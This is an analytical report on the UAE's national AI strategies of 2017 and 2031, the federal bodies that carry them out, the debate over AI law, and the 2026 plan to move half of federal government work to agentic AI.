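# The UAE's National AI Strategy 2031 and the federal bodies that carry it out

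## The strategy of 2017 and the National Strategy for AI 2031

The *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* is the main statement of the federal government's AI policy in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It sets eight objectives, ranging from branding to regulation, through which the country hopes to become a world leader in AI by 2031. The Cabinet, the federal council of ministers, adopted it in April 2019, eighteen months after the government announced a much shorter AI strategy. People still often confuse the two.

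The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler and government: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ras Al Khaimah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain and Fujairah. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the highest federal authority, and the Cabinet runs the federal government under it. According to the UAE Government's *The UAE Cabinet*, the Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, chairs the Cabinet and is also Ruler of Dubai. The Cabinet drafts federal laws, but each draft must go to the Federal National Council (a consultative assembly), the President and the Supreme Council. By contrast, the Cabinet can adopt a strategy at an ordinary meeting, and the strategy directs the ministries without creating law.

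The constitution also limits federal power. In Constitute's English text, *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)* (1971), one article lists the matters that the federation alone both legislates on and runs, including defence, telecommunications, education and public health. A second lists matters that it legislates on but does not run, such as labour relations and intellectual property. Everything else belongs to the emirates. AI is on neither list, so a federal AI strategy has clear authority in the federal ministries but depends on the emirates' cooperation in much of the rest of government.

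The larger emirates have their own AI programmes, which are separate from federal policy, though news coverage can easily confuse the two. Abu Dhabi wants to automate all of its government processes by 2027 and has committed AED 13 billion (about USD 3.5 billion) to the effort, according to the UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP*. Dubai's plan is meant to add AED 100 billion a year to that emirate's economy, according to the federal portal's page *Dubai Universal Blueprint for AI* (UAE Government, 2026). In September 2026 Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting using a platform for agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal), according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

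### The strategy of October 2017

Sheikh Mohammed announced the first AI strategy in October 2017. The official summary, the UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, has five aims:

- to help achieve the goals of UAE Centennial 2071
- to raise government performance at all levels
- to use an integrated digital system that solves problems and delivers services quickly
- to make the UAE first in AI investment across various sectors
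- to create a new market of high economic value

Both AI strategies serve UAE Centennial 2071, the long-range plan that the government launched in March 2017, according to Gulf Business' *UAE launches four new strategies to achieve 2071 goals*. The plan aims to make the UAE the best country in the world by 2071, a hundred years after the federation's founding. The UAE Government's *UAE Centennial 2071* lists four pillars: a future-focused government, excellent education, a diversified knowledge economy, and a happy and cohesive society. These goals are broad enough to cover almost any AI project.

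The 2017 strategy covered nine sectors: transport, health, space, renewable energy, water, technology, education, environment and traffic. Its five "themes" were closer to a list of tasks for the government: (1) form an AI council; (2) hold workshops and visit government bodies; (3) train technical staff and officials; (4) provide all services through AI and build AI fully into medical and security services; and (5) launch a leadership strategy and issue a law on the safe use of AI. The fourth and fifth were large commitments, and the official summary gives no date or budget for them.

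Officials presented the plan as the next step after electronic services and the "Smart Government" programme of 2013. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), AI could save governments up to half their costs by reducing paperwork and streamlining transactions. The ministry gave no basis for the figure. Its list of sectors included agriculture and "smart consumption", which are not in the list above, and left out renewable energy, environment and traffic, so the list was evidently not final at launch.

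### Dating the 2031 strategy

The confusion between the two strategies has an official source. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of national AI policies. Its entry *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), which the UAE's own contact point submitted, combines the eight objectives of the 2031 strategy with a start year of 2017. ESCWA, the United Nations commission for Western Asia, lists the plans separately in its own database, as *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*.

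ESCWA is right, because nobody could have written the longer document in 2017. It describes a 2018 AI summer camp as already over, announces courses for officials "starting Q4 2018", and refers to the 2019 World Government Summit, the government's annual conference in Dubai, as a future event. The latest works in its reference list are from 2018. Officials must have finished the text in late 2018 or very soon after.

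The Cabinet's adoption of the strategy is easier to date. The Government of Dubai's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019) is dated 21 April 2019, a Sunday, which agrees with the Sunday meeting in Gulf News' *Cabinet clears 10-year artificial intelligence strategy*. A fuller official account, Dubai Media Incorporated's *Mohammed bin Rashid*, lists eight objectives and five first-phase sectors that match those in the strategy document, so the Cabinet adopted this strategy in substance, though perhaps not in its final wording.

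The date the full text was first published is less clear. The web address of the Arabic edition, the UAE Government's *استراتيجية الإمارات الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2021), suggests it was uploaded in July 2021, more than two years after adoption, but the text may have been published earlier.

The strategy remains in effect. In June 2026 the government assigned a new AI and Data Authority to develop and lead the national AI strategy, according to Gulf News' *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. In November the Cabinet approved a separate strategy for agentic AI in government, as reported in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*.

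### The eight objectives

Each objective in the 2031 strategy has one or more instruments. The AI Office, which is the office of the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, is to set up or broker most of them.

1. *Reputation.* The government would market the country to AI talent and investors under a brand, "UAI", and award a UAI seal to companies with safe, efficient and ethical AI. The seal has four levels of approval: public sector, private sector, institutional and product. These look more like four kinds of applicant than four grades of quality. The strategy refers to the highest international standards but has no criteria of its own.

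2. *Competitive sectors.* The government would fund or broker pilot projects in five priority sectors. Public bodies, companies or consortia could design them, and funding would depend on how well a pilot fitted the reasons for choosing its sector. One pilot already existed: the AI Office had paid for research on an algorithm that detects tuberculosis in X-rays.

3. *An ecosystem for AI companies.* An Applied AI Accelerator would support domestic start-ups with incubator funds, mentoring and shared knowledge. Alongside it the government planned a network of researchers and industry experts, incentives for foreign firms to open regional offices, and help for local firms selling abroad.

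4. *Government services.* National AI Challenges would give funding, mentoring and data to the best ideas for tackling problems on which the UAE does badly by international comparison, such as obesity, heart disease, road deaths and air quality. The AI and Blockchain Council, with members from all the emirates, would work out where government itself could use AI. Tax filings and the payment of fines were among the services that the government wanted on shared digital platforms.

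5. *Talent.* Free courses would teach residents the basics, and more than 5,000 people had already received training through the 2018 summer camp. A third of each year's graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, about 2,000 students, would get extra training in AI. So would every senior official, down to the level of director-general.

6. *Research.* A National Virtual AI Institute would link researchers and outside partners, once the AI Office had surveyed what capacity the country had. The government also wanted to bring in well-known visiting researchers through a "Key Thinkers" programme and to open a digital library of AI research in English and Arabic.

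7. *Data.* A data-sharing programme would release government data in one consistent standard, ready for machine learning, on a single secure infrastructure. The starting point was poor, as the government admitted: 537 open datasets, against 1,280 in Turkey and more than 10,000 in Canada.

8. *Governance.* The AI and Blockchain Council would review the national approach to data management, ethics and cybersecurity, along with good practice in foreign legislation. Abroad, the UAE would host expert roundtables and work with France towards an intergovernmental panel on AI, on the pattern of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

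The government planned to begin with visible activity (objectives 2 to 4) and to build up talent, research, data and governance more gradually. It expected the reputation in objective 1 to come mostly from success in the other seven.

### Why these five sectors

The case for AI in resources and energy starts with oil, of which the UAE was the world's fifth-largest exporter. The extraction industry already relied on modelling software, and the move to renewable power and more efficient desalination would create further uses for AI. The government estimated the possible gain in resources and utilities at AED 91 billion.

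Logistics and transport had a smaller expected gain, AED 19 billion, but the sector had places where companies could test AI at scale. About 60 million people a year passed through Dubai's airport and 26 million through Abu Dhabi's, and Jebel Ali was the largest marine terminal in the Middle East. The government was considering uses in air traffic management, baggage handling and boarding.

Tourism and hospitality was a successful and highly visible export. Software that predicts what visitors want might also spread to other customer services, and this seems to have mattered more than tourism itself. The government cited a figure of AED 136 billion in support, but it covers services and trade as a whole, so it is of little use for assessing hotels.

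The government expected few opportunities in healthcare, but expected some of them to be world-leading. It thought an unusually diverse population, patient records and a genome-sequencing programme in Dubai could help with rare diseases and with regional diseases that drug companies neglect. It saw cybersecurity more as a necessity than an advantage, since wider use of AI would make the economy easier to disrupt, though it also saw promise in small local security firms.

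Size of gain clearly didn't decide the list. The government expected the largest gains in finance, resources, construction and retail trade, and only resources became a priority. What mattered more was whether the country had something others lacked, such as a port, an airport or a body of data. Several of those assets are in Dubai, and the genome programme belongs to Dubai's own health authority, which brings back the federal difficulty: ministers in the Cabinet could name the sectors, but emirate bodies held some of the doors. (There may once have been a sixth sector. The text introduces "three other sectors" as emerging ones and then describes two.)

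Set against the list of 2017, the change is considerable:

| Sector in 2017 | Purpose in 2017 | Place in the 2031 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Fewer accidents, lower operating costs | Still a priority, now centred on airports and ports |
| Health | Less chronic and dangerous disease | Still a priority, now centred on data and diagnostics |
| Renewable energy | Managing facilities | Part of resources and energy, together with oil |
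| Water | Studies to find water sources | Part of resources and energy |
| Space | Accurate experiments, fewer costly mistakes | No longer a sector |
| Technology | Higher productivity, help with general spending | No longer a sector |
| Education | Lower costs, more desire to learn | No longer a sector; training is objective 5 |
| Environment | More forest planting | No longer a sector; air quality is a possible national challenge |
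| Traffic | Fewer accidents and jams | No longer a sector; road deaths are a possible national challenge |

Tourism, cybersecurity and oil are new priorities in the National Strategy for AI 2031. The 2017 list consists largely of things a government provides to its residents, while the later one leans towards things the country sells, with cybersecurity as the exception. The government said its priorities would probably change as the economy matured.

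### Borrowed models and a national test bed

Much of the 2031 strategy surveys what other countries were doing around 2018 and presents their programmes as possible models. The brand is modelled on Singapore's "Smart Nation" campaign, and the national challenges follow an Australian programme. To illustrate support for new companies, the strategy describes a Hong Kong accelerator that took 10% of a start-up for USD 120,000, alongside a Singaporean scheme that gave researchers up to USD 250,000 to solve an industry's problem. It cites the United Kingdom's Alan Turing Institute as an example for research and Estonia's X-Road, which links government and private databases, as an example for data.

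The government did little to examine whether these foreign models would work in the UAE. Five established universities and a research council created the Turing Institute, whereas the UAE, according to the strategy, had no strong academic tradition to draw on. Estonia built its data system as a small unitary state, but a comparable system in the UAE needs the federal government and seven emirates to agree on a standard.

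The more original idea is to use the country as a test bed. The UAE has a strong government and a large state-owned commercial sector, so the state can give a company a pilot site and data, train the staff and try out the rules, all at once. Foreign firms get a place to experiment, and the UAE gets the technology early. In the longer run, the government wanted to move from adopting AI to building and exporting it. I think that last step is the doubtful one for any test bed, because a visiting company can run its pilot and leave with what it learned. The accelerator and the training were the government's way of addressing this.

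The document is also less firm than its title suggests. The executive summary sets the goal of becoming "the world leader in AI", while the minister's foreword aims for the UAE to be one of the leading nations. Many instruments are described only as things that "could" exist. None of the eight objectives has a budget, and apart from the training figures, there are almost no numbers for checking progress on them. The headline estimate of up to AED 335 billion in extra growth covers what automation might add across the economy and is not tied to any one instrument.

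The National Strategy for AI 2031 gives binding rules the least attention. Objective 8 has "effective regulation" in its title, but it contains only a review, a set of roundtables and a proposed international panel. There is no draft law, regulator or list of forbidden uses. The strategy omits the law on the safe use of AI, which was one of the themes of 2017. On privacy, the government only called Europe's General Data Protection Regulation an opportunity to reconsider how companies handle consumer data.

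This was partly deliberate. The government argued that AI changes too fast for settled rules and that guidelines drawn from real pilots would be more usable than abstract principles. The argument has some merit, since a detailed AI law from 2018 would have aged quickly. But it meant that the first pilots, including those with hospital data, would go ahead before the guidelines existed. The strategy's closest thing to a standard is the UAI seal, which rewards good companies but places no duty on the others.

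### Jobs at risk from automation

Under objective 5, the government cited estimates that automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in administration, support services and government, of which UAE nationals held around 125,000. The figures come from *The Future of Jobs in the Middle East*, a 2018 study by the consulting firm McKinsey for the World Government Summit. The risk matters more in the UAE than it would elsewhere because about 70% of employed Emiratis work in the public sector. In a 2016 survey of Emirati workers, 54% named an administrative post as their ideal future job.

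"Affect" is a loose word here, since a clerk who loses some tasks to automation may keep the job. The same study estimated that machines could take over around 43% of existing work activities in the UAE, compared with averages of 45% for six Middle Eastern countries and 50% worldwide. The government had doubts about the estimate because the method relied on American job descriptions, and it thought the growing youth population and the many visas tied to jobs might shape the workforce more than automation would. The estimate is also based on the technology of 2018, when software could do far less of an office worker's reading and writing than it can now.

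Objective 4 would automate the routine transactions that many of these people handle, and objective 5 would retrain them. The training plan doesn't quite match the automation plan, because the government set a target of training 100% of senior leaders in AI, while junior employees, who do more of the routine work, would be trained "on a more ad hoc basis".

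## The minister, the AI Office, the councils and the new authority

Omar Sultan Al Olama became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017, well before the federal government had a detailed AI strategy, and he still holds the post. He was the first AI minister in the world, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and Data Authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026). In 2020 his portfolio grew to include the digital economy and remote work.

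### The minister and the AI Office

Under the constitution, the President appoints ministers on the Prime Minister's proposal. A minister of state sits in the Cabinet but often has no full ministry, and official accounts differ on whether Al Olama has one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* refers to a "Ministry" of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications dating from 2020. When the government announced a merger in June 2026, it called the same body an "Office". The second name is closer to how the body has worked, since the AI Office sponsors projects, training and events.

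The AI Office's output is hard to separate from that of the AI and Blockchain Council, since Al Olama chairs the council and the two share a website. The council's page there, UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain, lists an AI course for government employees with the University of Oxford, a federally funded computing cluster open to researchers and start-ups, and an online library of Emirati AI code. It also lists the tuberculosis research from the 2031 strategy. Every foreign national needs a chest X-ray to check for the disease, so the health service has many images for training a diagnostic model. A similar project is meant to sort photographs from camera traps in wildlife reserves, which staff had been reviewing by hand.

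In September 2026 the office organised a five-day visit to American technology companies for more than 50 officials, most of them responsible for AI in their own federal or emirate bodies, according to Al Bayan's *50 رئيساً تنفيذياً يستكشفون أحدث تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The minister's job is also partly diplomatic. In July Al Olama represented the President at the United Nations dialogue on AI governance, Al Bayan reported.

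### The AI and Blockchain Council

The Cabinet formed this council by decision in 2018, at first under the name UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence. Gulf News' *UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence formed* lists the original members as the heads of digital government in all seven emirates and officials from the telecoms regulator and the Prime Minister's Office. The emirates therefore had most of the seats, which made sense given how much of government lies outside federal control.

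The government renewed the council in 2021 and added new members. A later membership list includes the under-secretaries of the energy and industry ministries, the director of the federal statistics centre, and officials from several emirates. Under-secretaries are the senior civil servants in their ministries, so the council had gained people who could put its ideas into practice.

The council needed them because it had little power of its own. It was to propose policies, identify areas of government that could use AI, advise on infrastructure and education, and deliver the 2031 strategy across the country. These tasks gave it no authority to order a ministry or an emirate to act.

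The council also reversed the strategy's order of work. Its first phase covered talent, research, data and governance, and in 2022 the council was only starting to plan the outcomes of the second phase, "AI activity". This order makes practical sense because a pilot project needs data and trained staff, but it delayed work in the priority sectors.

For the second phase the council had 12 subcommittees, chaired by senior officials. Unlock Blockchain, a trade news site, described the work of several in an undated report on a council meeting:

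- The ethics committee had completed a guideline on AI ethics.
- The procurement committee was drafting criteria that government bodies could use to judge AI systems before buying them.
- The data-sharing committee was working on how to collect government and private data for training AI systems.
- The education committee was looking for gifted students and developing teaching materials.
- The industry committee planned to train more than 100 industrial leaders with an AI university and a training centre.

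It is unclear whether the council still meets. The government did not mention it when announcing the new AI and Data Authority in June 2026, but it isn't one of the bodies in the merger, so it may still formally exist. The Authority now has the council's main job of proposing AI policy, and Al Olama leads both. The best reason to keep the council is that it has members from the emirates. The Authority is a federal body and will need the emirates' agreement for anything beyond the federal ministries.

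### The Data Office and the Council for Digital Economy

On paper, the UAE Data Office was the strongest of the older bodies. The President created it in September 2021 by decree-law, a form of legislation that he issues with the Cabinet's approval. *Federal Decree by Law No. (44) of 2021* (UAE Legislation, 2021) gave the office its own legal personality and budget, with financial and administrative independence. Its director general was to be appointed by federal decree and had to send the Cabinet an annual report. The office could approve standards for monitoring compliance with data protection law, receive complaints and carry out investigations.

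Hardly any of this happened. The decree-law had provided for the telecoms regulator to give the office administrative and logistical support for its first two years, but *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the office never became fully operational.

The Cabinet then set up the Council for Digital Economy in April 2022, again with Al Olama as chair. The council supports a strategy to double the digital economy's share of gross domestic product (GDP) from 9.7% to 19.4% within ten years, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet approves establishment of UAE Council for Digital Economy*. The same announcement quotes Sheikh Mohammed on raising the contribution "by 20 percent", which would take it only to about 11.6%. He presumably meant "to". The strategy had more than 30 initiatives in six sectors and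 five new areas of growth. The AI and Data Authority now also has the task of raising the digital economy's share of GDP, so this council too has a larger body working on the same goal.

### The reorganisation of 2026

In 2026 the government changed both the body that reviews AI policy and the body that prepares it. The first change came on 28 April, when Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Its chairman is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister who also heads the Presidential Court.

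The ministerial council reviews the policies, laws and strategies that federal entities submit and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council as Ministerial Council*. It also supervises plans to extend the use of AI in federal work, including the plan to move half of that work to agentic AI within two years. Sheikh Mansour chaired a review of that plan in September, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). The council's renaming put Sheikh Mansour, one of the most senior men in the federation, in charge of checking whether ministries adopt AI.

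(Abu Dhabi has an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which is an emirate body. The President created it as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*.)

The second change came on 14 June, when Sheikh Mohammed approved the AI and Data Authority, with Al Olama as chairman. It reports directly to the Cabinet. English-language sources also call it the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, as in *UAE creates Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (Ata, 2026). According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the authority takes over the functions of the AI Office, the Data Office and the digital government sector of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority.

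The Authority's mandate is much wider than the AI Office's was. It is to lead the national AI strategy, propose laws, set standards for AI and data, and make sure that federal entities comply with them. It will also manage government data, run national data platforms, oversee the design of digital services and support cybersecurity.

So one body will promote AI, build parts of the system, write its rules and check that others follow them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* describes this as a dual mandate, to speed up adoption while keeping public trust. The two aims may conflict, for example if a ministry wants to quickly launch an AI service that has a privacy problem. The minister responsible for spreading AI also chairs the body that ought to object. The Data Office, by contrast, would have been administratively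 independent under the 2021 decree-law.

The case for the merger is that the older arrangement didn't work. Morgan Lewis sees the merger as an attempt to end fragmentation that had left jurisdiction and enforcement unclear. The independent data regulator never properly opened, so it is also a weak comparison for the new Authority. But independence will matter more if the Authority starts to enforce data protection law.

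The Authority's legal basis is less clear than its mandate. The June announcement mentions the Prime Minister's approval but not a decree. Decree-laws established other federal bodies, including the Data Office and, under UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law No. (8) of 2025* (2025), the ambulance and civil defence authority. The AI and Data Authority probably needs one too, if only because an announcement can't repeal the decree-law that created the Data Office.

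The text of such a decree would settle several practical questions. The law firm Al Tamimi's *UAE establishes new Federal Authority for AI and Data* raises the most important one, which is whether the Authority will have powers to make rules, supervise and enforce. Morgan Lewis raises a smaller question about the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices that connect to a network. The telecoms regulator has overseen these devices so far and will continue to regulate telecoms, but the Authority might now oversee the data the devices collect.

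The merger also seems to have been unfinished three months after the announcement, because the AI Office still used its own name when it organised the American visit in September. This is weak evidence, since an office can keep its name inside a larger body.

### How a federal AI standard would pass through the system

Suppose officials want a standard that requires every ministry to record the decisions its AI agents make about residents and to let residents request a human review. The table shows what each body's role in such a standard would be, based on its stated mandate.

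| Step | Before the 2026 changes | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The AI Office or a subcommittee of the AI and Blockchain Council, with the telecoms regulator on digital services and, on paper, the Data Office on personal data | The AI and Data Authority |
| Review | The Ministerial Development Council | The Ministerial Council for AI and Development |
| Approval | The Cabinet | The Cabinet for a policy; possibly the Authority alone for a technical standard |
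| Enforcement | Mostly each ministry for itself | The Authority, for federal entities, with unknown penalties |

The approval step is uncertain because the Authority's mandate covers "proposing" policies and laws but "setting" standards. If officials wrote the record-keeping rule as a technical standard, the Authority might be able to issue it without a Cabinet vote. A right to human review that residents could enforce in court would almost certainly need legislation.

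The reform could make the most difference in enforcement. Before June, the AI Office could publish a guideline and hope that ministries used it. Now the Authority has an explicit duty to ensure compliance. In each ministry, a team led by the minister carries out the move to agentic AI, under a framework described in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The Authority would therefore have to correct other ministers' projects. Without penalties, it would probably have to take a serious dispute to the Cabinet.

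The standard would also apply only to the federal government. The Authority's announced power over compliance would not cover an emirate's police force or a private bank that used the same AI agent. Its task with the emirates is to "align" digital projects, which sounds more like negotiation than enforcement, and its announced functions include no clear power over private companies.

### Guidance, Cabinet policy and law

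Most of what these bodies have written about AI itself is guidance. The AI and Blockchain Council and the AI Office produced the ethics guideline and guides to AI, blockchain and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). One subcommittee was also asked to produce a tool that would let organisations check their own systems against the ethics policy. In 2024 the government added a charter on the development and use of AI, which has twelve principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight, but no penalties for organisations that ignore it.

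Cabinet policies have more force inside government. In April 2026 the Cabinet approved a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data for government services, and another that has entities collect data once and share it securely, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. It also approved a federal guide for digital projects. Ministries have good reason to comply because they answer to the Cabinet. However, the policies give residents no obvious claim against a ministry.

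The binding rules that apply to AI are mostly in laws written for other purposes. According to Al Tamimi, the UAE had no general federal AI law in mid-2026, and the relevant rules were in the cybercrime law, the penal code, the civil code and the data protection laws. If an AI system defamed someone or leaked their medical records, a court would have to start from these laws.

The federal data protection law (Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021) should matter most, since AI systems use so much personal data. It came into force in January 2022. But by mid-2026 the government had neither issued the regulations that would make it fully workable nor clearly designated a regulator for private companies, so businesses had little idea how the law would be applied. According to Morgan Lewis, the regulations are needed to settle the legal grounds for using data, people's rights over it, transfers abroad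 and the reporting of breaches.

By contrast, the country's financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own data protection rules and commissioners, who issue decisions and impose sanctions. Morgan Lewis suggests that the new Authority should learn from them. Given the free zones' experience, a lack of local expertise is unlikely to explain the federal delay.

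A planned law on AI in healthcare could become the first federal statute written mainly for AI. In May 2026 the Cabinet approved the drafting of a bill that would govern the development, licensing, accreditation and use of AI health systems. It would also cover health data, safety standards, legal liability, patients' rights and coordination with the emirates. At the same meeting, the Cabinet adopted a policy on digital healthcare and AI, which took effect while the law was still at the planning stage.

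Health is a sensible place to begin because a wrong diagnosis can cause obvious harm and medicine already has a licensing system that AI products could fit into. The constitutional position is also simpler than for AI in general, because public health is a federal matter.

### The argument over a general AI law

In 2018 the government's reason for avoiding detailed rules was the speed of technical change. Al Olama now makes a broader argument. In an October 2026 interview with CNBC, reported by Al Bayan, he described the UAE's position as cautious optimism and said the country would not slow AI down. He thought it completely wrong to hold back innovation or to ask companies to stop. He also said that the UAE already had regulations that anticipated problems without restricting companies, and that it was the only country with such rules.

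Guidance has advantages for the UAE government. The Authority can revise a guideline in weeks, and a ministry can try out an AI service without first working out whether an old statute allows it. Foreign companies may also prefer a country with few special rules for AI, which matters because the UAE wants to be a test bed. The Cabinet can direct its own ministries without a statute, so it has less need for a law than a government that mainly wants to control private firms.

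Asked about recent leaks and breaches at AI laboratories, the minister said that people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do. That is an odd position for a government that plans to hand half of its services and operations to such systems. His claim that the UAE's rules are unique is hard to assess because many of them are general laws or voluntary principles.

His argument about the companies was stronger. He argued that AI developers give the false impression of being non-profit bodies working for the public good by calling themselves "labs", when they are businesses that people should hold accountable. But this is a better argument for legislation than for guidance. A company can sign up to a charter and drop it when it becomes expensive, and a person harmed by its product can't sue it for breaking a principle.

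A week earlier, the columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji had argued in Al Bayan for AI legislation. Al Tunaiji begins with an algorithm that makes a decision about someone's future, and asks who reviews the decision and who is responsible if it is wrong. Al Tunaiji wants the law to divide responsibility among those who develop, operate and use an AI system, and to require transparency, data protection and non-discrimination. The proposal is compatible with the government's approach, since Al Tunaiji also wants flexible rules that leave room for innovation.

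The two positions are close enough for a compromise. The law could set out who is liable and when a person can demand a human review, and leave technical details to standards that the Authority updates. Al Tamimi see a mixed system like this as one possibility, alongside a comprehensive AI law or separate rules for each sector. The health bill, which covers liability and patients' rights, could be a model for the provisions set in law.

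Enforcing a general AI law would be harder than passing one. The UAE has had a data protection law since 2022, but it never issued the regulations for that law or fully opened the regulator it created. An AI law could have the same problems unless the Authority gets the staff and powers to enforce it.

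## Chief AI officers and the plan to move half of federal work to AI agents

A chief AI officer is responsible for AI within one ministry or federal authority. The Cabinet created the post under the title Chief Executive Officer for Artificial Intelligence. The government announced the first federal officers in September 2024, when Sheikh Mohammed met them in Abu Dhabi, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid meets Chief AI Officers in UAE Government*.

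The announcement did not say how many federal chief AI officers there are, and they are hard to count because Dubai has its own. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince of Dubai, appointed 22 to Dubai departments in June 2024. He has since become a federal Deputy Prime Minister, so he deals with both groups. In November 2025 he met more than 20 chief AI officers during the federal government's annual meetings, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025). But he spoke mostly about Dubai, and the officers could have come from either government. In Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy*, Al Olama claims that every federal and local entity now has a chief AI officer. About 50 federal entities take part in the government's AI programme, so if he is right, there should be roughly 50 federal officers.

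The chief AI officers' official purpose is to develop and expand the use of AI in government work. Al Olama said they carry out the AI strategy in each body because he can't oversee every department himself. He also called the role essential for accountability, but the 2024 announcement gave the officers no budget and no power to stop a project. Since then, officials have mostly reported on the officers' training and study trips to the United States. Each officer presumably also belongs to the minister-led team that brings AI agents into their entity.

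### The AI adviser to the Cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also be an advisory member of the ministerial council that reviews policy and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The system was meant to analyse decisions immediately, give technical advice and make policies more efficient, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*.

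On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Adviser System". Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, reported that its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies, laws and strategies, estimate their effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. The assistants also help ministers follow up on Cabinet decisions.

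It is unclear from the announcements whether the adviser and the advisory member are the same system. They probably are, because the adviser does the job Sheikh Mohammed had promised for the Cabinet, though it launched eight months after the planned start. It may not cover the rest of the 2025 plan, because the September launch was about ministers, not the boards of federal entities or state companies.

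Neither announcement gave the system a vote or the power to approve anything, so the ministers still decide. But the system could have a lot of influence, because if the assistants prepare the impact assessment, the foreign comparison and the recommendation, a minister with a crowded agenda may have little else to base a decision on.

### The decision of April 2026

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that the federal government would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years under the Agentic AI Project. He described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said AI could now run a series of actions without human intervention. The government expected lower costs, higher productivity and faster services.

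According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government would assess ministers, directors general and entities for two years on how well and how quickly they adopted the new way of working, and on their mastery of AI tools. A taskforce under Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, would direct the work, and Sheikh Mansour would oversee it. Officials now call the taskforce the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project.

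In May the Cabinet told the teams under each minister or entity head to set their own targets and indicators. It also approved a first list of services to convert, grouped by whether they serve citizens, residents, businesses or the general public.

At the same meeting the Cabinet launched a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Dubai Media Office lists five categories: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. A learning platform that uses agentic AI will adapt the courses to each employee's role and skills. The programme fills the gap the 2031 strategy left in the training of junior staff.

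Later that month more than 400 ministers and officials attended a retreat in Abu Dhabi, where the government launched its first four agents. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes their work:

- The procurement agent helps purchasing teams find suppliers and speeds up the paperwork.
- The tax auditing agent helps to verify data and review tax cases.
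- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the staff who answer the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults.

These are mostly tools for employees, which is a sensible way to begin but well short of autonomous decision-making. If the tax agent wrongly flags a return as suspicious, an auditor has a chance to catch the error before it harms the taxpayer.

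### From workshops to a strategy

In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs brought together more than 300 people from 50 federal entities and gave each entity 90 days to choose one service or operation, redesign it around agentic AI and launch it. Zawya, a business news site, lists the three phases as exploration, design and "implementation planning". Ending with planning seems inconsistent with the requirement to launch the service within 90 days.

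The participants favoured moving work to AI agents if it had many transactions and beneficiaries, clearly documented procedures and up-to-date data. Separate groups handled public services and internal operations such as procurement, human resources, legal affairs and audit. In August the committee added a group for strategic work, which includes planning, policy development and monitoring government performance. Its main principle was "humans lead and Agentic AI enables", according to Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*.

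The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have set themselves higher targets than the rest of the federal government. The ministry plans to convert 75% of its operations, services and specialised functions to AI agents, and the Presidential Court 75% of its services, according to TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. Both also have an award for their staff's three best AI agents.

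By Sheikh Mansour's review on 9 September, the 90 days were over or nearly over. Yet the ministerial council described the first phase as building skills, surveying services and setting priorities, and Aletihad reported that the projects entities had submitted would launch in the next phase. Some entities may have launched early, but the sprint seems to have produced mainly plans. Federal entities offer 1,633 digital services, so even 50 launches would have been a small start.

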